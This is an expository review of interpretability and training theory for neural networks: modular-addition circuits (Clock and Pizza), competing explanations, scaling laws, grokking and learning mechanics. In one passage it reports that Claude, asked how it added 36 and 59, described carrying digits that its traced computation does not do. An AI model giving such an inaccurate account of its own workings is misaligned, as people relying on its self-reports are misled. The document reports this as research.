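The formula describes the trained network closely. A table of the network's scores for every pair of inputs and every candidate answer has more than 1.4 million entries. The formula's five cosine terms, with one fitted coefficient each, account for 95 per cent of the variance in these scores. A good fit could still be a coincidence, or a side effect of something else the network does, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network.

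Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $7.2\times10^{-8}$. The network was already almost perfect, so the improvement made no practical difference, but it suggests that the rest was noise. The final weights read the answer from ten directions in the space of hidden activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

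Four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. As before, deleting the frequencies a network used made it perform worse than guessing, and deleting everything else improved its performance.

Some details are less certain. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing their activations with that formula's values raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Nanda and colleagues left the remaining 79 units as they were. They also inferred that two of the four attention heads did part of the multiplication, and later researchers have questioned this step most.

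### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock and argued that some networks use a different one. They trained networks to add modulo 59. In one design, the attention heads could not respond to the inputs, which left the network without an easy way to multiply. It still learned the task and placed the numbers on circles.

Zhong and colleagues proposed that this network takes the midpoint of the points for $a$ and $b$. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 3 and 5 and the midpoint of 2 and 6 both lie on the line from the centre to 4, while the midpoint of 9 and 11 lies on the line from the centre to 10. Because 10 is directly opposite 4, all three midpoints are on one line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 8 on a clock, and every other sum has its own line.

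 To find the sum, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or in other words which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. For one frequency the scores are

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is new and depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. When they are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have the centre as their midpoint, although their sums are different. The Pizza account therefore predicts that a network will give the right answer a lower score for some sums than for others with the same answer. In the example with $p=7$ and $k=1$, the right answer scores 0.90 for 0 + 1, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6, whereas on the Clock account it scores 1 each time.

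Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting each network down to one circle at a time. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula for 75 per cent. The network's accuracy was 33 per cent with one circle and 91 per cent with three, so the circles compensate for inputs that a single circle handles badly. In a network with ordinary attention, the scores for right answers depended much less on the distance between $a$ and $b$.

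### One algorithm or two?

Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers argue that when networks with nearly the same design appear to learn different algorithms for the same small task, the difference is superficial. If it were not, there would be little hope of finding general mechanisms in large networks.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both procedures to the Chinese remainder theorem. If an unknown number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 meets both conditions. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors like 7 and 13, but frequencies can narrow down the answer approximately. Frequency 14 hardly distinguishes answers that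 are 8 apart, and frequency 35 hardly distinguishes answers that are 42 apart. Using both leaves fewer candidates than using either alone.

This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if the frequencies are random, the number required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, by their formula, four random frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer more than 0.4 ahead of every wrong one. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically in transformers and in simpler networks, except for networks with a single hidden layer that don't learn their own representation of the inputs. Those networks use every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

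In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then examined the trained networks that Zhong's group had published, looking at what each hidden unit receives before it applies its threshold. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, these values formed the filled disc that comes from adding two points on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

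The Clock's formula can still be nearly right about the output, because hidden units can multiply without having a separate step for it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show how this works in a network with one hidden layer. Each unit adds two waves of the same frequency, shifted by an angle $\varphi$ that differs from unit to unit:

$$\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi) = 2\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right).$$

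For their proofs, He and colleagues let the unit square this sum, which is easier to analyse than a threshold. The unit's effect on candidate $c$ is then proportional to $\cos(wc+2\varphi)$, with exactly twice the shift. They found this doubling in trained networks, and also found that the shifts of units with the same frequency are spread evenly round the circle. Averaged over evenly spread shifts, every term that still contains $\varphi$ cancels, and what remains is

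$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

This is the Pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value. Each unit gives a distorted signal, but the distortions differ and cancel out, much as individual errors do in a majority vote.

The formula also predicts which wrong answers the network scores highest. Multiplying it out gives a half of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ plus a quarter each of $\cos(w(2a-c))$ and $\cos(w(2b-c))$, so the doubles of the two inputs score higher than other wrong answers. For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with all three frequencies, the right answer scores 1.25, the doubles, 6 and 3, score 0.375 each, and everything else scores −0.5.

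Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm depends on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. Both represent numbers as points on circles and add up evidence from several frequencies. They differ in how strongly the scores depend on the distance between the inputs, and Zhong's group measured a large difference in this dependence between their two networks. This looks more like a difference of degree than a difference between two unrelated procedures.

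### How Claude adds 36 and 59

These networks only do addition. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a collection of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One traces how the model adds 36 and 59. Single units in a large model often respond to many unrelated things, so Lindsey's group trained a substitute network with units that are easier to interpret and graphed how these units affected one another on a given prompt.

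The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer by combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get something near 92. The other deals only with the last digits, and has a unit that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum must end in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding column by column and carrying the 1, but nothing in the graph carries a 1. The rough estimate makes carrying unnecessary if it is accurate enough to rule out 85 and 105. Lindsey's group suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic during training. Claude's answer is a functional account of a procedure, and it seems to be false for the same reason it would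 be false of an adding machine with no carrying mechanism.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the small networks. Lindsey's group say that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among the successes. Even in those cases, a graph captures only part of the computation, because the substitute network doesn't reproduce the original exactly and the method takes as given which tokens the attention heads copy from. Reading one graph took hours, even though the prompts were a few dozen words at most. The method could have missed a carrying step, although the two paths leave little need for one.

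Later work has filled some of these gaps. In July 2025 another Anthropic team extended the graphs to show why attention heads attend to one token and not another. In October 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues explained how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a curve, and attention heads rotate this curve to compare the count with the line width. The team used this account to design strings of characters that made the model estimate the length of a line incorrectly. Finding an error that nobody would otherwise have looked for is stronger evidence for the account than a plausible graph.

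### Too many explanations

An explanation that passes such tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to detect whether two inputs differ, the same task as in the toy examples. With two hidden layers of three units each, the network was small enough to check every possible circuit.

Researchers found 85 circuits in a neural network that each gave the right answer with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping activations had exactly the effects that one of the algorithms predicted. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

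The toy network on the left above shows how this can happen. Its first unit adds the inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit fits the label "OR gate" perfectly if anything above 0 counts as "true", and fits "AND gate" just as well if only 2 does.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though not to one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

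Not all of these explanations conflict. An airliner can fly on either of its two engines, but that doesn't create two rival accounts of how it flies. Many of the 85 circuits may likewise just show that the network has redundant parts. Reading a unit as OR does conflict with reading it as AND, but neither reading is needed if we give the unit's actual values, 0, 1 and 2. Much of the disagreement may come from requiring every unit to be a logic gate and from using a task with only four different inputs.

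Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses of their own. One is to accept the surplus and count an explanation as good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Another is to require more of an explanation, for instance that it cover all of the network's states and show that whatever it leaves out has no effect. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit is enough, since an explanation isn't obviously wrong just because it involves one more unit than its rival.

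Later in 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network if the rules for translating activations into the algorithm's steps can be arbitrarily complicated. They obtained perfect scores on a swapping test even for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. An intervention is therefore informative only if there is a limit on how complicated the translation can be. The formulas for modular addition meet this condition well, since cosines of a few frequencies leave little room for adjustment.

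Competing explanations also arise in ordinary research. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), extended the circle mechanism to other operations, including combining two reshufflings of a set of objects. A year later, Dashiell Stander and colleagues reported that networks trained on reshufflings use a different mechanism, which sorts the reshufflings into groups. *Evaluating Explanations* uses this disagreement to show why the field needs criteria for choosing between explanations that both look valid.

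Wilson Wu and colleagues responded to the same dispute in 2024 by turning explanations into proofs. If an explanation captures how a network works, it should help to prove that the network is accurate without trying every input. Their own explanation, which combines elements of the earlier two, let them prove at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained on reshufflings of five objects. The proofs took a third of the time needed to check every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations. Asking for such a guarantee is like asking an approximate derivation of Kepler's law to state the size of its error.

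### What makes an explanation good

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. It must explain the network itself and not, for example, how a program picks words from the network's output. It must refer to things that exist in the network. It must give an unbroken chain of causes, so a correlation or a general law is not enough. It must also make predictions that could turn out false. The scaling law fails the third condition. Claude's story about carrying the 1 is easy to test, so the graph is evidence against it.

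They also distinguish two ways of being faithful to a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the activations at each layer. The toy networks show the difference, since each is a behaviourally faithful account of the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network has a single ideal explanation, which actual explanations approximate. Méloux's results are compatible with this, because an ideal explanation could exist even if the usual tests can't identify it. But given those results, passing the tests is weak evidence of having found it.

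For choosing between valid explanations, *Evaluating Explanations* lists a number of virtues drawn from the philosophy of science. It gives the most weight to three of them: simplicity, success with new data, and being hard to vary. The last comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

$$\log(\text{probability that } E \text{ gives to the data}) - \text{complexity of } E.$$

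The account of the network that adds modulo 113 is hard to vary. Replacing 14 with 15 in its list of frequencies would make the account no simpler, and it would then wrongly predict that deleting frequency 15 does damage. Adding a sixth frequency would also make it worse. The network's representation of its inputs contains a sixth, but the later layers hardly use it. By contrast, the labels AND and OR in Méloux's tiny network are easy to vary, since thousands of combinations fit equally well.

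The list of virtues also includes appealing to general laws or universal principles about networks. The paper finds that current methods often neglect this virtue, along with simplicity and the ability to connect separate observations.

### Does a mechanism amount to a theory?

A mechanism found in one network explains some of that network's behaviour. The five frequencies and the formula for the scores imply that the network will add pairs that were not in its training data, that deleting frequency 14 will harm its performance, and that deleting frequency 15 won't. These regularities hold for only one network, but an account that implies them is a first-order theory of them, just as an account of one clock's gears is a theory of how that clock keeps time.

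The list of frequencies describes one particular network, and Nanda's other networks had different lists. For a prime modulus no frequency is better than another, because multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns one into any other. The frequencies are like the planets' distances from the Sun, which Newton's theory uses but doesn't explain. The rule for combining the frequencies corresponds to the law of gravity.

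Only studies of other networks and tasks can show how general this rule is. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same use of trigonometric identities in a network that does arithmetic with pictures of numbers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the rule to multiplication. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents, and the exponents repeat after six. For example, $3=3^1$ and $5=3^5$, so their product is $3^6$, which is 1, just as 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Earlier researchers thought that networks multiply in a much messier way because they looked for the frequencies of the numbers rather than of the exponents.

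Language models provide some evidence too. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three models with six to eight billion weights place numbers on a helix, a circle stretched along a line, and add by rotating it. But a year earlier, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had studied some of the same models and concluded that the models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb. The last-digit path in Claude performs addition modulo 10, but its units look more like entries in a table than points on a circle.

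A general theory would also have to predict where the mechanism stops applying. McCracken and colleagues have made a start with a conjecture that covers both addition and reshuffling, though they say it remains untested on the many operations in between. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circles a "robust empirical regularity" of networks that learn modular addition. By that description, the recurrence of the mechanism across networks is an empirical law. The mechanism explains how each of these networks adds, but not why training produces circles in all of them.

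## Why training produces the mechanisms it does

A network with enough hidden units could add modulo 113 without using circles, by storing the answer to each of the 12,769 pairs separately as a lookup table. The network's design permits either method, yet training keeps producing circles. Explaining why requires a second-order theory, which must rule out the table as well as allow the circles. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about a similar demand on theories of the human mind.

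### John, Mary and two grammars

People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity and used it to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. They held that thoughts, like sentences, are built from parts according to rules, so a mind that can form one of these thoughts has the parts and rules it needs to form the other. They argued that a network could just as well have one ability without the other.

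Kenneth Aizawa objected that rules for combining symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. Phillips and Wilson illustrate the problem with two grammars. The first has three rules, which we can write as

$$\text{Thought}\to\text{Agent loves Patient},\qquad \text{Agent}\to\text{John or Mary},\qquad \text{Patient}\to\text{John or Mary}.$$

It produces all four thoughts about who loves whom, and without any one of its rules it produces none, so the four abilities stand or fall together. The second grammar can't produce "Mary loves John", although it allows either person in either role. We get such a grammar by replacing the first rule with

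$$\text{Thought}\to\text{John loves Patient, or Agent loves Mary}.$$

The theory that the mind combines symbols by rules is compatible with both grammars. Someone could add the assumption that the mind's grammar is of the first kind, but by Aizawa's standard this assumption is as *ad hoc* as an epicycle, because the only way to confirm it is to confirm the theory. Independent support can remove this objection. Phillips and Wilson suggest that Jupiter's moons could have provided such support for epicycles if astronomers had known about them in time.

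Neural networks have the same problem. Only some settings of the weights produce systematic behaviour, and learning doesn't explain that behaviour unless there is a reason why it should find those settings.

Phillips and Wilson's own answer comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the maps between them. A product of two sets $A$ and $B$ is a set $P$ with two maps, $p_A$ to $A$ and $p_B$ to $B$, that meets the following condition. For any set $Z$ with a map $f$ to $A$ and a map $g$ to $B$, there is exactly one map $u$ from $Z$ to $P$ such that

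$$p_A(u(z)) = f(z) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_B(u(z)) = g(z).$$

Let $A$ be the possible agents and $B$ the possible patients, and let $Z$ have a single member, which $f$ sends to Mary and $g$ sends to John. With the first grammar, $u$ has to send that member to "Mary loves John". The second grammar has no such thought, so the condition fails. It would also fail if a grammar had two separate thoughts with Mary as agent and John as patient, because $u$ could then send the member to either one. Only a grammar with exactly one thought for every pair of agent and patient meets the condition.

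The full explanation uses an adjunction, which is a particular kind of match between two functors. A functor maps one whole system of objects, and the maps between them, to another. Phillips and Wilson call their theory higher-order for this reason. They use "first-order" for a theory about mental representations and the processes that transform them, while their own theory is about how those processes relate to each other. Their theory also has the form of a second-order theory as this report defines it, because it is meant to explain why people have the first grammar and not the second.

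Phillips and Wilson's theory excludes the second grammar, but a critic can still ask why a mind should form products. A mind with only three of the four thoughts wouldn't break any law of mathematics. Without evidence for products besides systematicity itself, assuming them is hardly better than assuming the first grammar. Phillips and Wilson can fairly reply that every theory has to start from some principle, but their theory doesn't explain how evolution or learning would make a brain follow this one.

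For artificial networks, we can study that process directly. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on commands such as "jump", "walk" and "walk twice", but the networks almost always failed on "jump twice". Five years later they trained a network on a long series of small tasks that each required combining newly introduced words, and it almost always succeeded on commands of this kind. So whether a network is systematic can depend on how it was trained, and a second-order theory of networks has to include training.

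### Strong patterns come first

The best-understood theory of training is about networks too simple for practical use. A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no thresholds, so each layer only multiplies and adds. It can compute only what a single layer can, but it learns differently, and Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out exactly how in 2014.

Take an input that passes through a weight $u$ and then a weight $v$, so that the network multiplies it by $a = uv$. If the right multiplier is $s$, the loss is $\tfrac12(s-uv)^2$. For very small steps, gradient descent gives

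$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(s-uv), \qquad \tau\frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(s-uv),$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. If $u$ and $v$ start out equal, they stay equal, and the rate of change of $a = u^2$ is $2u$ times that of $u$. Therefore

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

The factor $a$ makes learning slow while the weights are small, and $s-a$ stops it when the task is done.

In a larger network, the same equation applies separately to each pattern in the training data. Suppose a network has to list the properties of canaries and robins. They share four properties (feathers, wings, beaks and eggs), and each has one of its own, yellow for canaries and a red breast for robins. A table of these properties, with a column for each bird, a row for each property, and 1s and 0s as entries, is the sum of two patterns. One is the average bird, with a 1 for each shared property and a half for each colour.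 The other is the difference between the birds, which adds a half for a bird's own colour and subtracts a half for the other bird's.

A pattern's strength is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The average bird has eight 1s and four halves, so its strength is $\sqrt{8+1}=3$. The difference has four entries of plus or minus a half, so its strength is 1. If both patterns start at $a=0.001$, the equation gives the following values.

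| Time (in units of $\tau$) | Average bird ($s=3$) | Difference ($s=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 |

At time 2 the network has almost completely learned the average bird and hardly anything about the difference. It rates yellow at 0.52 for canaries and 0.47 for robins. The time a pattern takes to reach half its strength from a small start $a_0$ is

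$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right),$$

which is 1.33 for the average bird and 3.45 for the difference. With a single layer of weights, the equation would be $\tau\,da/dt = s-a$, and both patterns would reach half strength at time 0.69. The order in which they appear is therefore an effect of depth.

The exact solution requires small starting weights that already line up with the patterns, and inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable. But Simon and colleagues report that networks with thresholds also often learn simpler functions before complex ones, and that small starting weights, greater depth and noisier training steps strengthen this tendency.

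If training continues for long enough, the network learns both patterns, and the order in which it learns them does not affect the result. With only one hidden unit, it can learn only one pattern, the average bird, no matter how long it trains. Saxe's equation is a first-order theory of how training proceeds. It explains why a finished network has one pattern and not another only if training stopped early or the network was too small for both.

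### Two ways to derive a scaling law

In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues extended the idea of learning things in order to language models. They proposed that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which it learns in order of how often they are useful. If the $k$-th most common skill is needed with a probability proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and a missing skill adds the same amount to the loss whenever it is needed, a model with the first $n$ skills has an extra loss proportional to

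$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \int_n^\infty k^{-(1+\alpha)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If every skill takes up the same number of weights, $n$ is proportional to the model's size $N$, and the extra loss is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. This is the size term of the scaling law fitted to Chinchilla.

The model also predicts how loss falls when the amount of text is the limit. Suppose a network must see a skill some fixed number of times to learn it. In $D$ tokens, the $n$-th skill comes up about $D\,n^{-(1+\alpha)}$ times, so the number of skills learned grows as $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ and the extra loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. The exponent for text should therefore always be smaller than the exponent for size, $\alpha$. With the 2022 constants for Chinchilla, the size exponent of 0.339 implies 0.253 for text, and the fitted value was 0.285. The corrected constants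 of 2024 fit the data better but agree less well with the theory. Their size exponent of 0.348 implies 0.258 for text, but the fitted value is 0.366, which is larger than the size exponent.

The theory does better on an artificial task. Michaud's group trained networks on hundreds of small puzzles, some much more frequent than others. The loss on each puzzle dropped suddenly, earlier for the more frequent puzzles, while the average loss over all of them fell smoothly as a power law. A smooth scaling law is therefore compatible with abilities that appear abruptly.

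Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan had already derived the same kind of law without assuming that networks learn separate skills. They supposed that the data vary in $d$ independent ways and that a network with $N$ weights divides this $d$-dimensional space into about $N$ pieces, each with its own linear approximation. Each piece is then about $N^{-1/d}$ wide. The error of a linear approximation grows as the square of the width, and the loss grows as the square of the error, so the loss is proportional to $N^{-4/d}$. An exponent of 0.35 would mean that $d$ is about 11.

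Both derivations are first-order theories of the scaling law, and a good fit to the law isn't evidence for one over the other. Testing which is right would take an independent measurement of $d$, or a list of skills with their frequencies. The skills can't just be words, since the $k$-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$, which would make $\alpha$ nearly zero. According to Simon and colleagues, the exponents may also depend on the network's design and the training algorithm.

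### From memorizing to adding

Networks that learn modular addition often start by memorizing the training examples. They soon answer all of them correctly but fail on new pairs of numbers, which they learn to add after much more training. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that two circuits compete inside the network, one that memorizes and one that adds. Either can bring the training loss close to zero. Larger scores reduce the loss further, but they normally require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes during training. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores with small weights. If the adding circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorizes first and then gradually shifts weight to the adding circuit.

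Varma and colleagues built a simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables, so that gradient descent could only adjust how strongly each table counted. The simulation reproduced the delay. When they made the adding table less efficient than the memorizing one, the test loss never fell, and when both tables could be learned equally fast, it fell without a delay.

The theory also predicts how the amount of training data affects what a network learns. Memorizing takes more weight with every added example, while a circuit that adds correctly already handles new ones. If memorizing took one unit of weight per example and adding took 1,000 units in total, the critical size would be 1,000 examples, with memorizing more efficient below it and adding more efficient above it. A network that has learned to add should therefore go back to memorizing if training continues on a small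 enough part of its data. Near the critical size, a network's accuracy on unseen examples should improve late and only partly. Changing the strength of weight decay should not move the critical size, because the penalty affects both circuits alike.

Nobody had reported either kind of behaviour before Varma and colleagues observed both. One of their networks levelled off at 83 per cent accuracy on new pairs. Networks often forget old skills when they learn from new data, but here removing data was enough to cause forgetting, which is good evidence for the theory.

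The two circuits may not be entirely separate, though. He and colleagues found that the circular patterns were already growing while their network was memorizing, mixed with other patterns that helped it fit the training pairs and that weight decay later removed. On this account, the network refines rough circular patterns instead of replacing one circuit with another. They also found that the network first memorized pairs that appeared in the training data in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, and at that stage did worse than before on pairs that appeared in only one order.

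In either version, the efficiency argument explains why the network learns to add rather than memorize, but not why it adds with circles, because any efficient method of adding would fit the argument equally well.

### Why circles win

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) addresses why training produces particular mechanisms. A network's margin is the smallest lead that the right answer has over the best wrong answer on any example. Larger weights give larger margins, so a fair comparison holds the total size of the weights fixed. An earlier theorem implies that, as the penalty on large weights shrinks toward zero, the margin of the network with the lowest total loss approaches the largest possible value.

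Morwani and colleagues worked out which networks have the largest margin for adding modulo a prime $p$, among networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input instead of applying a threshold. If there are at least $4(p-1)$ units, every network with the largest margin has exactly one frequency in each active unit and uses every frequency somewhere. Other weights without this single-frequency structure also get every sum right, but their margins are smaller. The result covers the whole addition table, so it doesn't depend on networks needing to generalize to new pairs.

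A rough calculation shows why several frequencies are better than one, and how much the result depends on how one measures the size of the weights. In these networks, a unit's output is proportional to the cube of its size. Morwani and colleagues measure a network by adding up the cubes of its units' sizes, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up the squares. If a fixed total is shared equally among $K$ frequencies, each with the same number of units, the lead is divided by $K$ under their measure and by $K^{1.5}$ under weight decay. The table below gives the leads for $p=113$, with Nanda's five frequencies in the second row.

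| Frequencies | Lead before dividing | Cubes held fixed | Squares held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 56 (all) | 56.5 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

Using one frequency does poorly on both measures. Using all 56 does best on the measure in the theorem, but using five does better than using all 56 on the ordinary measure. This may be part of why Nanda's transformers used only a few frequencies, although neither the theorem nor this calculation covers transformers.

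To check their theorem, Morwani et al. trained networks of the kind it describes, with the unusual penalty. The margin approached the predicted maximum, and the weights formed the predicted waves. Networks with ordinary thresholds and weight decay also developed single-frequency units. He et al. nevertheless consider the unusual penalty a gap, because a theorem that relies on it doesn't explain standard training. The theorem also identifies the best solution without showing that gradient descent reaches it.

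### A race between frequencies

He and colleagues followed how a unit's weights change during training. The weights start out random, as a sum of waves of all the available frequencies. These frequencies then grow in parallel, and one comes to dominate.

While the weights are small, each frequency in a unit has an input wave for each of the two numbers and an output wave. In the simplest case all three have the same size $x$ and are already aligned. Each grows at a rate set by the product of the other two, and weight decay shrinks it in proportion to its own size:

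$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Cx^2 - \lambda x.$$

Without weight decay and with $C=1$, the solution is $x = x_0/(1-x_0t)$. A frequency whose $x$ starts at 0.02 grows without limit as $t$ approaches 50, while one that starts at 0.01 only reaches 0.02 by then. The approximation fails before $t=50$, but by that point the frequency that started largest is already much larger than the others. With weight decay, a frequency that starts below $\lambda/C$ shrinks toward zero.

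The growth rate also depends on alignment, through the cosine of the angle by which the output wave is out of line with the input waves. The winner is typically a frequency that started out relatively large and well aligned. All frequencies are equally good here, so the winner depends on chance, whereas in Saxe's network the stronger pattern wins because of the data. In a network with 512 units that He and colleagues trained to add modulo 23, each of the 11 possible frequencies won in some of the units.

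This explains why one unit has frequency 14 and another has 35, but it assumes that waves are the right thing to follow. We could also write the starting weights as a sum of spikes, one for each number. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive the waves from the training data instead of assuming them. They call this the forward question, as opposed to the reverse question of which circuit a finished network contains.

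Wang and colleagues start from the addition table. If we hold $a$ fixed, the answer is $b$ shifted round the circle by $a$ places. Shifting a wave gives a wave of the same frequency, whereas shifting a spike gives a spike in a different place. They show that, as long as the weights are small, the training data affect the gradient mainly through these shifts. Each frequency therefore grows or shrinks without affecting the others, which isn't true of spikes.

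The same reasoning should work for other operations, so Wang and colleagues tried XOR on the numbers from 0 to 63. XOR compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. For example, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011, so their XOR is 110, which is 6. The patterns that keep their identity under XOR are Hadamard patterns rather than waves. Each Hadamard pattern is based on a particular set of binary digits, and its value for a number is $+1$ if an even number of those digits are 1s and $-1$ otherwise. Wang and colleagues predicted that a network would build its units from these patterns, and in the trained network, each unit that grew large did concentrate on a single pattern.

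The theory also implies that the units' response must have a squared term, because the growth of the waves depends on it. In line with this, networks with squaring units learned to add new pairs, while those with purely linear units or tanh units (an S-shaped response with no squared term near zero) did badly. An earlier study by He and colleagues found something similar by altering a network after training. The network still added perfectly when they replaced its thresholds with squares, but when they used cubes it did only about as well as guessing.

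Wang and colleagues also explain why, in networks trained partly on wrong answers, the loss at first falls faster on examples with random answers than on correct ones. Early in training, examples that share an input number and an answer reinforce each other. In a correct addition table no two examples share both, because each $b$ gives a different answer for the same $a$. If a tenth of the answers in a complete table for $p=113$ are random, a correct example shares an input number and an answer with 0.2 other examples on average, and a random one with 2.0. Memorization therefore has an early advantage for reasons unrelated to a rule.

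These calculations hold only while the leading terms dominate, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that they cover all of training. In a small test modulo 7, about half of the units settled on a frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted the frequency for 93 per cent of those units. The method doesn't strictly apply at the sharp corner that ordinary thresholds have at zero, although networks with these thresholds learn the task well.

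### A mechanics of learning?

Simon and colleagues believe that results like these belong to an emerging science, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe how training changes a network, mostly by means of coarse averages, and make predictions precise enough to fail. They give five lines of evidence that such a science is possible:

1. Some simplified networks, such as deep linear ones, have exact solutions.
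2. Networks become easier to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity.
3. Simple empirical laws hold for coarse quantities, such as the loss and the sharpness.
4. Theorists can work out the effects of settings that engineers would otherwise adjust by trial and error.
5. Networks with different designs often end up alike. For instance, two kinds of image generator can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

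Research on very wide networks helps explain whether mechanisms form at all. In one experiment, a network with 200 hidden units was trained to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by a small factor, its weights grew and clustered around the directions that the three units used. With a large factor, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved. The same design and task can thus produce either a network that learns new features or one that relies on its initial random features.

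Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature is a direction in the space of activations, or that only a few features are active at once. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. It could also explain why the mechanisms arise, much as evolution explains the structure of organisms. Interpretability researchers would find phenomena for the theory to explain, as they did with the circles.

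Critics replied in 2026 that some theory of this kind may well exist, but that so far it mostly re-derives what experiments had already shown. They also see few practical uses for it. The main exception is a rule for choosing settings such as the step size on a small network and reusing them on a wide one, but the critics argue that engineers could find such rules by experiment or from much simpler models. They add that learning mechanics isn't meant for discovering which algorithm a particular network has learned.

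The two sides give conflicting accounts of how useful the rule is. According to a summary of the paper by Simon and colleagues, the rule is now used to train production-scale language models, whereas the critics had heard from engineers that academic theory of this kind was little help. Simon and colleagues also point to new training algorithms and to methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data. They don't claim that a full theory of language models is close.

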